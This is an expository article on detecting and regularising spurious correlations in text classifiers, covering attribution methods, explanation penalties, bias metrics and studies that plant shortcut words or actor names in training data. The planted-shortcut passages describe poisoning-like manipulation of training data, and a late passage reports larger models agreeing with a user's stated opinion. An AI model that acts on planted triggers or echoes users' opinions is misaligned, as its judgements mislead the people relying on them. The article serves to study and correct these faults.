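# Detecting and regularising spurious correlations in text classifiers

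## Spurious correlations and the ways word importance is measured

A text classifier is a program that labels text, for example by marking an email as spam or legitimate, a review as positive or negative, or a comment as toxic or harmless. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, and it learns whatever patterns help it reproduce those labels. Some of these patterns are accidents of how the examples were collected. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a text feature and a label that holds in the training data but does not justify the label. A *shortcut* is a spurious correlation that a trained model uses.

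Researchers look for shortcuts with *importance scores*, also called attributions, which measure how much a word or phrase contributed to one prediction. When the scores reveal a shortcut, researchers can retrain the model with a penalty on the importance of the words involved, a technique called *explanation regularisation*. The simplest version needs a list of words drawn up in advance. It is much less clear whether such a penalty can also handle combinations of words, or patterns more general than any word list.

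Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a toxicity classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic, although the sentence contains nothing toxic, and gave "I am straight" a probability of 0.085. The two sentences differ only in an *identity term*, a word that names a social group.

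Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced errors of this kind to word frequencies in the training data. In their Wikipedia data, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About one comment in ten was toxic, which implies that roughly 60% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. Ordinary training lowers the model's *classification loss*, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Raising the toxicity score whenever "gay" appears lowers that loss, whether the word makes comments toxic or merely appears in toxic comments. Raising the score also increases the loss on harmless comments containing the word, but by the same arithmetic these made up only about 0.2% of the data.

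Dixon and colleagues checked this diagnosis by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to even out the counts for identity terms. They measured AUC, the probability that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one. On test sentences full of identity terms, AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960, whereas adding the same number of randomly chosen passages gave 0.946. The gain is small, but the comparison with random passages suggests that it came from balancing the data rather than adding more.

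### What makes a correlation spurious

In most sciences, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both follow the phase of the moon, although altering the tide would not brighten the night. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) applied this idea to text in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They call an association spurious when it comes from confounding, such as a common cause of both the feature and the label, and no causal path connects the two. One can test for this by making a *counterfactual edit*, a small rewrite that changes only the feature, and checking whether the original label still fits. For example, replacing "gay" with "straight" in "I am gay" leaves a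 harmless sentence harmless, so the word has no bearing on the label there.

A second definition needs only counts. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed that in a language task no single word should carry any information about the label. Given any word $x_i$, the probability $p(y \mid x_i)$ should be the same for every label $y$, and every departure from that counts as spurious. They test for departures with

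$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share of one label among the $n$ occurrences of the word and $p_0$ is the share that an even spread would give. With two labels, a word that goes with one of them 55% of the time gets $z = 1$ after 100 occurrences, which is unremarkable, and $z = 10$ after 10,000. Collecting more data in the same way therefore makes a bias easier to detect without making it smaller. Gardner and colleagues model the bias as a person who discards unwanted pairings of word and label with probability $r$. The expected share then settles at $1/(2-r)$ however large the dataset grows.

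By this standard, "amazing" is a spurious sign of a good film review, because a competent reader would allow for negation or sarcasm before deciding. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this groups together two different kinds of correlation. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive labels in sentences such as "the pizza was amazing". Both words are spurious in the statistical sense, but only "pizza" is also spurious in the sense that replacing it leaves the sentiment unchanged, since replacing "amazing" can reverse it.

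A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose writers negate half of their adjectives in both positive and negative reviews, so that "wasn't disappointing" is as common among positive reviews as "was delicious". Neither the negation nor the adjective then predicts the label by itself, but changing either one flips it, so a word count would not reveal that they matter. Eisenstein concludes that someone who knows the task has to decide which correlations are a threat.

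Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make the causal view more exact with two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if the word were replaced with another. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the word to a text with another label would produce the label in question. The director's name "Spielberg" in a film review scores low on both. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because a reader needs it to decide the label but cannot decide from it alone. Joshi and colleagues call both words spurious, since neither suffices for the label, but a model should ignore "Spielberg" and use "not" together with the words around it.

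This matters for identity terms, which can be irrelevant to the label in one sentence and relevant in another. "Gay" is irrelevant to whether "I am gay" is toxic. But in a sentence that calls for the extermination of immigrants, the word "immigrants" is part of what makes it hate speech, and replacing it with "mosquitoes" would change the label. No single target for the importance of identity terms can be right for both sentences. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) also extends the statistical definition from single words to some combinations of features, on the grounds that a model able to exploit the former can exploit the latter too.

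### A correlation in the data and a shortcut in the model

Counts over training data show that a shortcut is available, but not whether a model uses it, which varies from model to model. Gardner and colleagues therefore also tested trained models on single-word inputs, comparing words with high and low $z$. The data came from two collections for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. On one collection, words with high $z$ raised the probability of their associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with low $z$, while on the other the difference was 2 points.

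Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied, with no unnecessary changes. A linear model, which adds up one weight per word, scored 80% on the original reviews and 51% on the rewritten ones, about the level of guessing. Among its heaviest features were "romantic" for positive and "horror" for negative. BERT clearly learned something very different from the same 1,700 or so reviews, since its accuracy dropped only from 87.4% to 82.2%. Shortcuts may not explain all of the linear model's drop, because some of the rewrites depend on quotation marks or a single qualifier, which a sum of word weights handles badly.

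Much of the work in this field uses BERT, a model Google released in 2018. BERT is *pretrained*, which means its developers first trained it to fill in missing words in a large body of general text. It turns each word or word fragment into a vector of numbers, called an *embedding*, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update each vector with information from the others. To make a classifier, a developer puts a special marker at the start of the text, attaches a small output layer to the marker's final vector, and then *fine-tunes* the model by continuing to train it on labelled examples.

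Classifiers that can read context still make this error. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin et al., 2020) reports that a fine-tuned BERT labelled a New York Times sentence about "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred" as hate speech.

Most of the evidence on importance scores and penalties comes from models about the size of BERT (roughly a hundred million parameters) or smaller. Current leading language models are far larger. The gap between BERT and the linear model suggests that findings about shortcuts may not carry over from one kind of model to another.

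### Four ways to score a word

The scores below are all *post-hoc explanations*, accounts of a prediction that someone computes after the model has finished training. They often disagree, and a crude toy classifier is enough to show why. Let $g$ be 1 if a comment contains "gay" and 0 otherwise, let $u$ be 1 if it contains an insult and 0 otherwise, and let the toxicity score be

$$s = \min(1,\; 2g + u).$$

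The toy model has a built-in shortcut, since the word "gay" alone raises the score to its maximum of 1. The comment to explain is "stupid gay film", where $g = 1$, $u = 1$ and $s = 1$.

**Input times gradient** multiplies each input value by the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly:

$$\phi_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}.$$

In the toy comment, $2g + u$ equals 3, far above the ceiling, so small changes to the input don't affect the output. The gradient is therefore zero, and "gay" gets an importance of 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, identified this weakness using a similar function that rises to 1 and then stays flat.

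Their remedy, **integrated gradients** (IG), adds up the gradients along a straight path from an empty input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + a\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, da.$$

For text, the empty input is usually a set of zero embeddings, and a word's importance is the sum of the attributions over the dimensions of its embedding. In the toy example, $2g + u$ equals $3a$ at a fraction $a$ of the way along the path, so the score rises until $a = 1/3$ and is then flat. Over that first third, "gay" has a gradient of 2 and the insult has a gradient of 1, so their importances are 2/3 and 1/3. These add up to 1, which is the difference between the scores of the real input and the empty input. This property, called *completeness*, holds for IG in general.

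Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients (IG) from axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a faulty model from a faulty importance score. The axioms still leave some choice between methods. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, while a rival method from game theory splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that every proof of IG's uniqueness fixes the path and the class of permitted methods in advance. A practical concern is that the points along the path are fractions of word embeddings, which don't correspond to any text a person could write.

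**Occlusion** is more direct. It masks a word or phrase $p$ and records how much the score falls:

$$\phi(p) = s(x) - s(x \text{ with } p \text{ masked}).$$

Masking "gay" in the toy comment leaves "stupid", which alone keeps the score at 1, so the importance of "gay" is again 0. In "gay film", its importance would be 1. An occlusion score therefore describes a word in one context, and another strong word nearby can completely hide a shortcut.

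**Sampling and occlusion** (SOC), which Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, weakens this dependence. A language model proposes replacements for the words near $p$, and the method averages the occlusion score over the set $R$ of proposals:

$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\Big[s(x_r) - s(x_r \text{ with } p \text{ masked})\Big]$$

where $x_r$ is the text with its neighbouring words replaced by proposal $r$. Suppose the language model offers "new", "short", "French" and "dumb" in place of "stupid". Masking "gay" lowers the score by 1 in the first three versions and by 0 in the last, so its SOC importance is 0.75. Jin and colleagues used 20 samples and replaced the ten words nearest the phrase. On film reviews classified by BERT, SOC scores for phrases had a correlation of 0.66 with people's ratings of the same phrases, against 0.41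 for plain occlusion. Agreement with people is encouraging but indirect evidence, since a model with a shortcut ought to receive scores that look wrong to people. The method also lays the ground for *interaction scores*, which measure how much the importance of one phrase changes when another is absent.

### Attention weights

Many language models contain attention layers, which produce weights that closely resemble importance scores without extra computation. An attention layer assigns each position $t$ in the text a weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$ of the vectors $h_t$ at those positions. A large weight may not be a reason for the prediction, though it is easy to read it as one.

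Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words matter to a prediction. They used LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text word by word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradient-based scores was only about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also easily found different weights that left the output unchanged. For one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the substitute weights on "was".

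Different attention weights can produce the same output. Earlier layers mix information between positions before attention acts, so two positions can carry the same value. If both carry the value 1, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation result but disputed the second result, on substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for a separate substitute for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention, and the resulting weights differed less from the originals. They then passed the weights to a simple model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of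 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the weights from the newly trained models. The original weights therefore carry information about which words matter. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) provides some further support, because the same training procedure failed to produce different attention patterns for question answering and NLI.

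Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention gives *an* explanation, one of several possible ones. A search for shortcuts needs a stronger claim, because an auditor wants to know whether the prediction would change if the word were removed. Attention is a poor guide to that because of the low correlations, which neither side disputes.

### From a score to a penalty

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write the training objective in a general form that covers most versions of the technique:

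$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. The *explanation loss* $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ grows with the distance between the model's importance scores and the scores people say it should have. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the explanation loss relative to the classification loss. Training is ordinary when $\lambda$ is zero, but a very high value may produce a model that matches the desired scores and predicts fewer labels correctly.

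The desired scores can come from *human rationales*, the words an annotator marks as the reason for a label, or from a word list. With a list of identity terms and a target of zero, the explanation loss is typically the sum of $\phi(w)^2$ over the listed words in each text. The importance method used in the loss is called the *guided attribution*. It has to be differentiable, so that training can use its gradient, and take little enough compute to run repeatedly.

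The choice of guided attribution matters, as the toy classifier shows. For "stupid gay film", the penalty on "gay" is 0 under input times gradient and occlusion, 0.44 under IG and 0.56 under SOC, so the first two methods would not correct the shortcut on this comment. Training may also reduce the penalty while the model continues to use the word in a way that the guided scores miss. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also examine each trained model with attribution methods that were not used in the loss.

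### Measuring success

Accuracy on held-out data from the same source is a poor measure of progress, because the spurious correlation holds there too. In the Wikipedia data, a classifier could mislabel every harmless comment that mentions "gay" and lose only about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

One alternative is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) data, test data drawn from a different source than the training data. Kaushik and colleagues trained on film reviews and tested on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Kennedy and colleagues tested hate speech classifiers on New York Times articles that mention identity terms, assuming that none of the articles is hateful. Accuracy on such a set measures only false alarms, and a classifier that never detected hate speech would score 100%, so accuracy should be reported alongside a measure of how much hate speech the classifier correctly detects.

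A low OOD score can also have causes other than a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues tested one NLI model on two sets of sentence pairs in which the sentences share most of their words but one does not entail the other. The model scored 56% on a purpose-built set with unfamiliar grammar and 94% on pairs from the same source as its training data.

*Template test sets* control the wording more tightly. Dixon and colleagues inserted identity terms into fixed phrases, some harmless ("I am a ... person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all ..."), to produce 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. If a classifier's output differs between two terms in the same phrase, the difference must come from the terms. However, the examples are artificial, and Liu and Avci caution that such sets may carry the biases of the people who write them.

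Template sets are the usual basis for the *false positive rate difference* (FPRD), which Dixon and colleagues call the false positive equality difference:

$$\text{FPRD} = \sum_{t \in T} \left|\,\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t\,\right|.$$

FPR is the share of all harmless texts that the classifier flags, and $\text{FPR}_t$ is the share of harmless texts containing the identity term $t$ that it flags. If three equally common terms have rates of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the overall rate is 0.2 and the FPRD is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. Because FPRD is a sum, it tends to grow with the number of terms, and values from different term lists are not comparable. It also does not measure errors that are equally frequent for all terms, so a classifier that flags every text has an FPRD of zero.

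FPRD also depends on the threshold score at which the classifier starts to flag a text. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) presents measures that need no threshold, and a test set of real comments in which crowd workers marked references to identity.

*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the subgroup of examples the model handles worst. With toxicity data, the groups might be toxic and harmless comments, each with and without an identity term. A model that flags every comment containing "gay" would score zero on harmless comments with that word, even if its average accuracy were high. Someone has to define the groups beforehand, so the measure can miss a shortcut that nobody suspected, as can a penalty on a word list.

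## Planted shortcuts: testing whether importance scores reveal them

Importance methods often disagree, and agreement with people is only indirect evidence that a method is right, so researchers test the methods on shortcuts they plant themselves. They add words to some training texts so that the words predict the label, confirm that the trained model uses them, and check whether an importance method ranks those words first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that this provides a ground truth for what the model relies on, which human rationales cannot provide.

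Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, worked out such a test for text. They used Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity and two collections of film reviews: SST2, with about 20 words per text, and IMDB, with texts about ten times longer. They copied a random sample of the texts, inserted invented words at random positions, and set each label by a fixed rule, whatever the text was about. These additions made each dataset 20% larger. They tried three rules:

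- **Single token:** one invented word always means label 0 and another always means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same two words determine the label, but only if a third invented word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both words are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-word rules imitate a real shortcut. BERT classifiers trained on IMDB reviews learn to rely mostly on ratings such as "3 out of 10", although "3" alone doesn't indicate the reviewer's opinion of the film. To keep any invented word from predicting a label on its own, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single invented words into ordinary texts without changing the labels.

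Two checks confirmed that the models used the planted rule. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, the models scored at least 99.7%. Models of the same design trained without the rule scored 50% on those texts, the same as guessing, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. On ordinary test texts, planting the shortcut lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed it.

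Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, call a model like this a "grey box". The researcher knows which cue the model must be using, but not how the model computes with it.

### Which methods find the planted words

Bastings and colleagues measured *precision*, the share of the planted words that a method places at the top of its ranking. For a shortcut of two words, they looked at the top two places. Besides input times gradient and integrated gradients (IG), they tested two other kinds of score. The *gradient length* is

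$$\phi_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert_2,$$

which measures how sensitive the output is to a word's embedding, without regard to direction. *LIME* masks random subsets of the words, often thousands of times, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words remain. The weights of the linear model are the importance scores. The results below are for the toxicity comments.

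| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Input times gradient | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| IG, starting from zero embeddings | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| IG, starting from a mask (BERT) or unknown-word (LSTM) embedding | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
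| LIME | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

No method is best for both kinds of model. Gradient length is close to perfect on BERT and poor on the LSTM, while input times gradient does much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Gradients vanish when the output reaches a ceiling, but gradient length can still rank words near that point because these classifiers approach their ceiling through a smooth curve applied to the final output. The curve shrinks the gradients of all the words by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. Gradient length doesn't show which label a word favours, since a length is never negative.

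On BERT, IG from zero embeddings has exactly the same precision as input times gradient in all nine combinations of dataset and rule. This is probably because BERT rescales each embedding to a standard size before its first layer. Shrinking the embeddings towards zero then barely changes what the later layers receive, so the path that IG follows adds no information. In explanation regularisation, a penalty computed on such scores would often fall on the wrong words.

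Combinations of words are harder to find than single words. For the LSTM on IMDB reviews, the precision of input times gradient dropped from 1.00 for a single token to 0.35 for a token in context. A precision near 0.5 can mean that a method finds one of the two words but ranks the other far down. With gradient length on the LSTM, for example, a reader had to go about 13 words down the ranking, on average, to find both words of an ordered pair in a toxicity comment. Someone auditing real reviews this way might see "3" highlighted and not connect it with "out of 10".

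Even a perfect ranking can put both words at the top without showing that they matter only together. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that importance scores don't reveal such interactions. They did not test methods designed to measure interactions, but Jumelet and Zuidema did, using small networks that had learned to recognise strings from artificial grammars. Some methods recovered the grammar, but performance varied widely, and success on the artificial strings did not reliably predict success on English sentences.

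The same doubt applies to the invented words. Bastings and colleagues planted rules without exceptions, using words that occur nowhere else, whereas a natural shortcut usually involves an ordinary word that predicts the label less reliably. They also trained each model only once.

### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, came closer to a natural shortcut by planting actors' names. They cut IMDB reviews down to two sentences and replaced some of the actors' names so that one arbitrarily chosen actor was associated with positive reviews and another with negative ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the reviews.

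The model learned the shortcut from very few examples. With planted names in 72 training reviews (0.3%), it correctly classified 84% of positive test reviews that had their original names. Inserting the "bad" actor lowered this to 54%. On negative reviews, inserting the "good" actor lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. A misleading name still lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points when each name appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews and a fifth of those had the opposite label.

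Eshuijs and colleagues then traced the shortcut through the model. Each layer of GPT-2 has several *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text, and a *feed-forward* part, which processes each position separately. The technique, called path patching, runs the model on a review twice, once with the planted name and once with a random name of the same length and gender. It then repeats the first run, replacing one component's output with its output from the second run. If this changes the model's preference between the labels a lot, that component carries the shortcut.

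A few attention heads in the last two layers had the largest direct effect on the label. Further patching showed that these heads depended mainly on feed-forward blocks, especially the one in the first layer. Eshuijs and colleagues infer that early feed-forward blocks retrieve information about the actor at the position of the name, and that late heads move it to the end of the text, where it pushes the model towards a label.

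To test this account, the researchers ran positive reviews containing a random name but inserted the traced signals from the run with the "bad" actor. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the actor's name was actually in the review. The traced route therefore accounts for a little over half of the effect on positive reviews and about two thirds of the effect on negative ones. The traces of rarer names were spread over more components, so weak shortcuts may be harder to locate this way.

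### Head-based Token Attribution, step by step

Eshuijs and colleagues used these findings to develop an importance method, *Head-based Token Attribution* (HTA). It relies on GPT-2 classifying a text by predicting a word at the text's last position $T$, here "A" for negative or "B" for positive.

1. Define the *label difference* of any vector $z$ inside the model as $\text{LD}(z) = z \cdot (w_A - w_B)$, where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the model's output weights for the two answers. A large positive value pushes towards A and a large negative value towards B.
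2. Run the model once on the text. Compute the label difference of what each attention head adds at the last position, and keep the set $H$ of heads whose label difference exceeds a threshold in size.
3. For each head $h$ in layer $l$ that remains, and each word $i$, take the vector $x_i^{l-1}$ that reaches the layer at that word's position. Multiply it by the head's matrix $W^{l,h}_{VO}$, which gives the content that the head would pass on from there, and compute the label difference of the result.
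4. Multiply this by the attention weight $A^{l,h}_{T,i}$, which says how much of that content the head moves from word $i$ to the last position.
5. Add up the results over all the heads in $H$:

$$\text{HTA}_i = \sum_{(l,h)\in H} A^{l,h}_{T,i}\; \text{LD}\!\left(x_i^{l-1} W^{l,h}_{VO}\right).$$

Suppose a single head passes the threshold and gives an attention weight of 0.3 to an actor's surname and 0.6 to "the". If the label differences of the content at those positions are 5 and 0.1, the HTA scores are 1.5 for the surname and 0.06 for "the", whereas attention weights alone would rank "the" first. HTA therefore avoids part of the problem that Jain and Wallace found with attention, because it accounts for what each position contributes as well as its attention weight.

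But the mixing of information between positions still affects HTA. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge that HTA may give a full stop a high score if earlier layers have gathered the sentence's meaning there. In "4/10", HTA gave the higher score to "10", since the model can only interpret the rating once it has processed both numbers.

The test compared the importance scores of planted and random names in 1,000 positive reviews. HTA and LIME separated the two groups better than IG did. HTA also left a wider gap between them, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off without knowing which names were planted. HTA needs one run of the model per text, whereas LIME needed at least a thousand.

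Switching off the heads that HTA had identified reduced the average damage caused by misleading names from 30 percentage points to 6, while accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point. This is encouraging evidence for corrections that target a shortcut's path through the model instead of a list of words. However, it comes from one small model and one kind of shortcut, and other heads can sometimes compensate for those switched off.

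### Confirming a suspicion and finding the unexpected

In these tests, the researchers knew which shortcut to look for. Eshuijs and colleagues, for instance, compared only the scores of names and did not test whether a name's score would stand out from those of all the other words in a review. An auditor who already suspects that a classifier relies on the word "gay" can likewise collect comments containing it and examine its scores. Without a suspected word, the auditor has to consider thousands of words, many of which have high scores for good reason, and may be reading texts in which the shortcut never appears.

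Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this harder task in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They experimented only on images, using hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. They trained models on data in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background marked one class. They called a model "spurious" if adding the mark moved more than 85% of other images into that class, and "normal" if every mark moved fewer than 10%.

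They measured how similar the importance maps were to an ideal map that highlights only the mark, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with the tag, IG reached 0.67, so importance scores can confirm that a model relies on a visible mark. The background blur was much harder to detect, even for someone looking for it.

The scores also gave false alarms. On dog photographs with the tag, the similarity for IG was 0.79 when the model relied on the tag and 0.77 when it did not, so someone looking at those maps could hardly tell a faulty model from a sound one.

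Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal models on images without the mark, to imitate an auditor who does not suspect a shortcut. They conclude that the maps give no reliable warning. The results are less clear, because the IG maps for hand X-rays did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35, which counts as weak on their own scale. However, an auditor usually has no normal model for comparison, and a map of an image without the mark cannot point to it.

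Their experiment with 200 people is more direct evidence. Participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier. For spurious models, participants who had received no warning gave a median rating of 4 without any explanation and 3 with importance maps. The maps made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Warning participants about possible spurious signals didn't change either median. The median fell to 2 only when participants had both the warning and a method that tests for a concept chosen in advance.

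*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that applies to every type of explanation and argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations.

How far the image results apply to text is uncertain. A highlighted surname may be easier to interpret than a patch of an X-ray, because a word is readable on its own. But text can also contain shortcuts that, like a blurred background in an image, aren't tied to one specific feature. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) reports that detectors of fake news and sarcasm used text length as a shortcut. Highlighting individual words would not reveal this shortcut, and penalising a list of words would not remove it.

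### Comparing datasets to produce a list of suspects

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to find unsuspected shortcuts by comparing two datasets for the same task. They treated the words whose importance differed most between the datasets as possible shortcuts. For example, "Spielberg" might matter in film reviews but not in restaurant reviews, whereas "great" should matter in both.

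They took the attention weights from BERT's final layer, multiplied them by the probability of the predicted label, and averaged them for each word over a whole dataset. They then took the logarithm of each word's share $I_t$ of the total and subtracted a penalty for rare words:

$$\hat I_t = \log I_t - \frac{\lambda}{\log(1 + c_t)},$$

where $c_t$ is the number of times the word occurs and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Without this correction, a word that appeared only a few times could reach the top by accident. After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 on each dataset, they subtracted one set from the other. If "Spielberg" scored 0.9 on films and 0.2 on restaurants, for instance, its difference of 0.7 would put it far above "great", with perhaps 0.95 and 0.93.

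The comparison assumes that genuine words matter in every dataset and spurious words in only one, but both assumptions can fail. For example, "delicious" is a good reason to call a restaurant review positive, but it rarely appears in film reviews. Wang and colleagues therefore added a check with synonyms. They replaced each suspected word with words of similar meaning and removed it from the list if the model's accuracy hardly changed. In one kitchen product review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive, which suggests that the prediction depended on the particular word.

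The synonym check cannot catch a shortcut that both datasets share. If two collections of comments both link "gay" with toxicity, the word is important in both and is never flagged for checking. The check could also wrongly pass a spurious word, because a model that treats "gay" and "homosexual" alike would give the same answer after the replacement. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found that different question-answering datasets contain the same types of shortcuts. When the test datasets were poorly chosen, models' rankings by out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy were unrelated to how much the models relied on shortcuts.

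Wang and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each suspect word determined the sentiment of sample sentences, and counted the word as a true shortcut if the workers said it did not. The table gives the share of true shortcuts among the top 50 words after each step.

| Reviews | Importance alone | After comparing datasets | After the synonym check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
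| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The list for kitchen reviews consisted mostly of brands and products, such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex". For film reviews, however, two thirds of the words on the final list were not spurious, so a person still has to check the list before penalising the words on it. Using integrated gradients (IG) instead of attention gave similar results.

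Another test used biographies of surgeons and physicians from which other researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians. Six of the top ten suspected shortcuts were gendered words such as "she" and "his", and the top 50 contained nine of the twelve gendered words that the dataset's creators had listed as impermissible.

Masking the suspected shortcuts during training reduced the accuracy gap between men's and women's biographies from 5.5 percentage points to 0.9, mostly because accuracy on women's biographies fell from 99.5% to 92.4%. Accuracy on men's biographies also fell slightly, so the gap narrowed even though the model became worse for both groups.

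*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) looks for words that may be spurious by comparing a single model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moves the embeddings of spurious words close to those of genuine ones, so a change in a word's nearest neighbours can indicate that it is spurious.

### Larger models used as classifiers

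Models larger than BERT and GPT-2 might rely less on shortcuts because they have learned far more about language. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, roughly ten to a hundred times as many as BERT. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the planted shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. In the other, they distinguished attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the shortcut.

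In the training data, one form of the shortcut appeared in 95% of the examples with one label and 5% of those with the other. The test data reversed these proportions. The fine-tuned models had an average AUC of 0.06 to 0.08 on maths and 0.27 to 0.38 on biographies, where 0.5 is chance. Models trained on balanced data reached at least 0.69 on maths and 0.94 on biographies. The larger models had learned the planted shortcuts, and on maths they used almost nothing else.

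The same models did badly on maths even without fine-tuning, with an AUC of 0.11, because they already tended to agree with the user's opinion. They had learned this shortcut in earlier training, without anyone planting it. An auditor usually cannot inspect that training data, and so cannot look for the shortcut by counting words and labels. Averaging the predictions for each text over edited versions that cover every form of the opinion raised the AUC to 0.61, but this only works if someone has already identified the shortcut.

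A medical example shows the same kind of reliance without fine-tuning. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. When they varied one gender word and kept the clinical evidence the same, the answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. Hypertension was the most affected.

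They also developed a correction that doesn't require knowing the shortcut or having a list of words. It measures the model's preference between "yes" and "no" at successive layers, and uses how that preference develops to decide whether to adjust the answer. The correction is only partial. For hypertension, it lowered the rate of changed answers from 53.5% to 38.0%.

Other results appear to favour large models. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, used a language model to rewrite news and rumours so that tone, sentiment or word choice was associated with one label in training and the opposite label in testing. When the shortcut was whether the vocabulary was simple or complex, the average accuracy of a BERT-based classifier fell from 78.1% to 7.0%. Llama 3, prompted without training on the task, fell only from 58.8% to 56.9%.

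Wan and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that large models are less prone to superficial correlations, because the prompted models never saw the altered training data and so couldn't learn the planted link. The result for BERT is more informative. The shortcut was a style spread over many words, so no short word list would have covered it.

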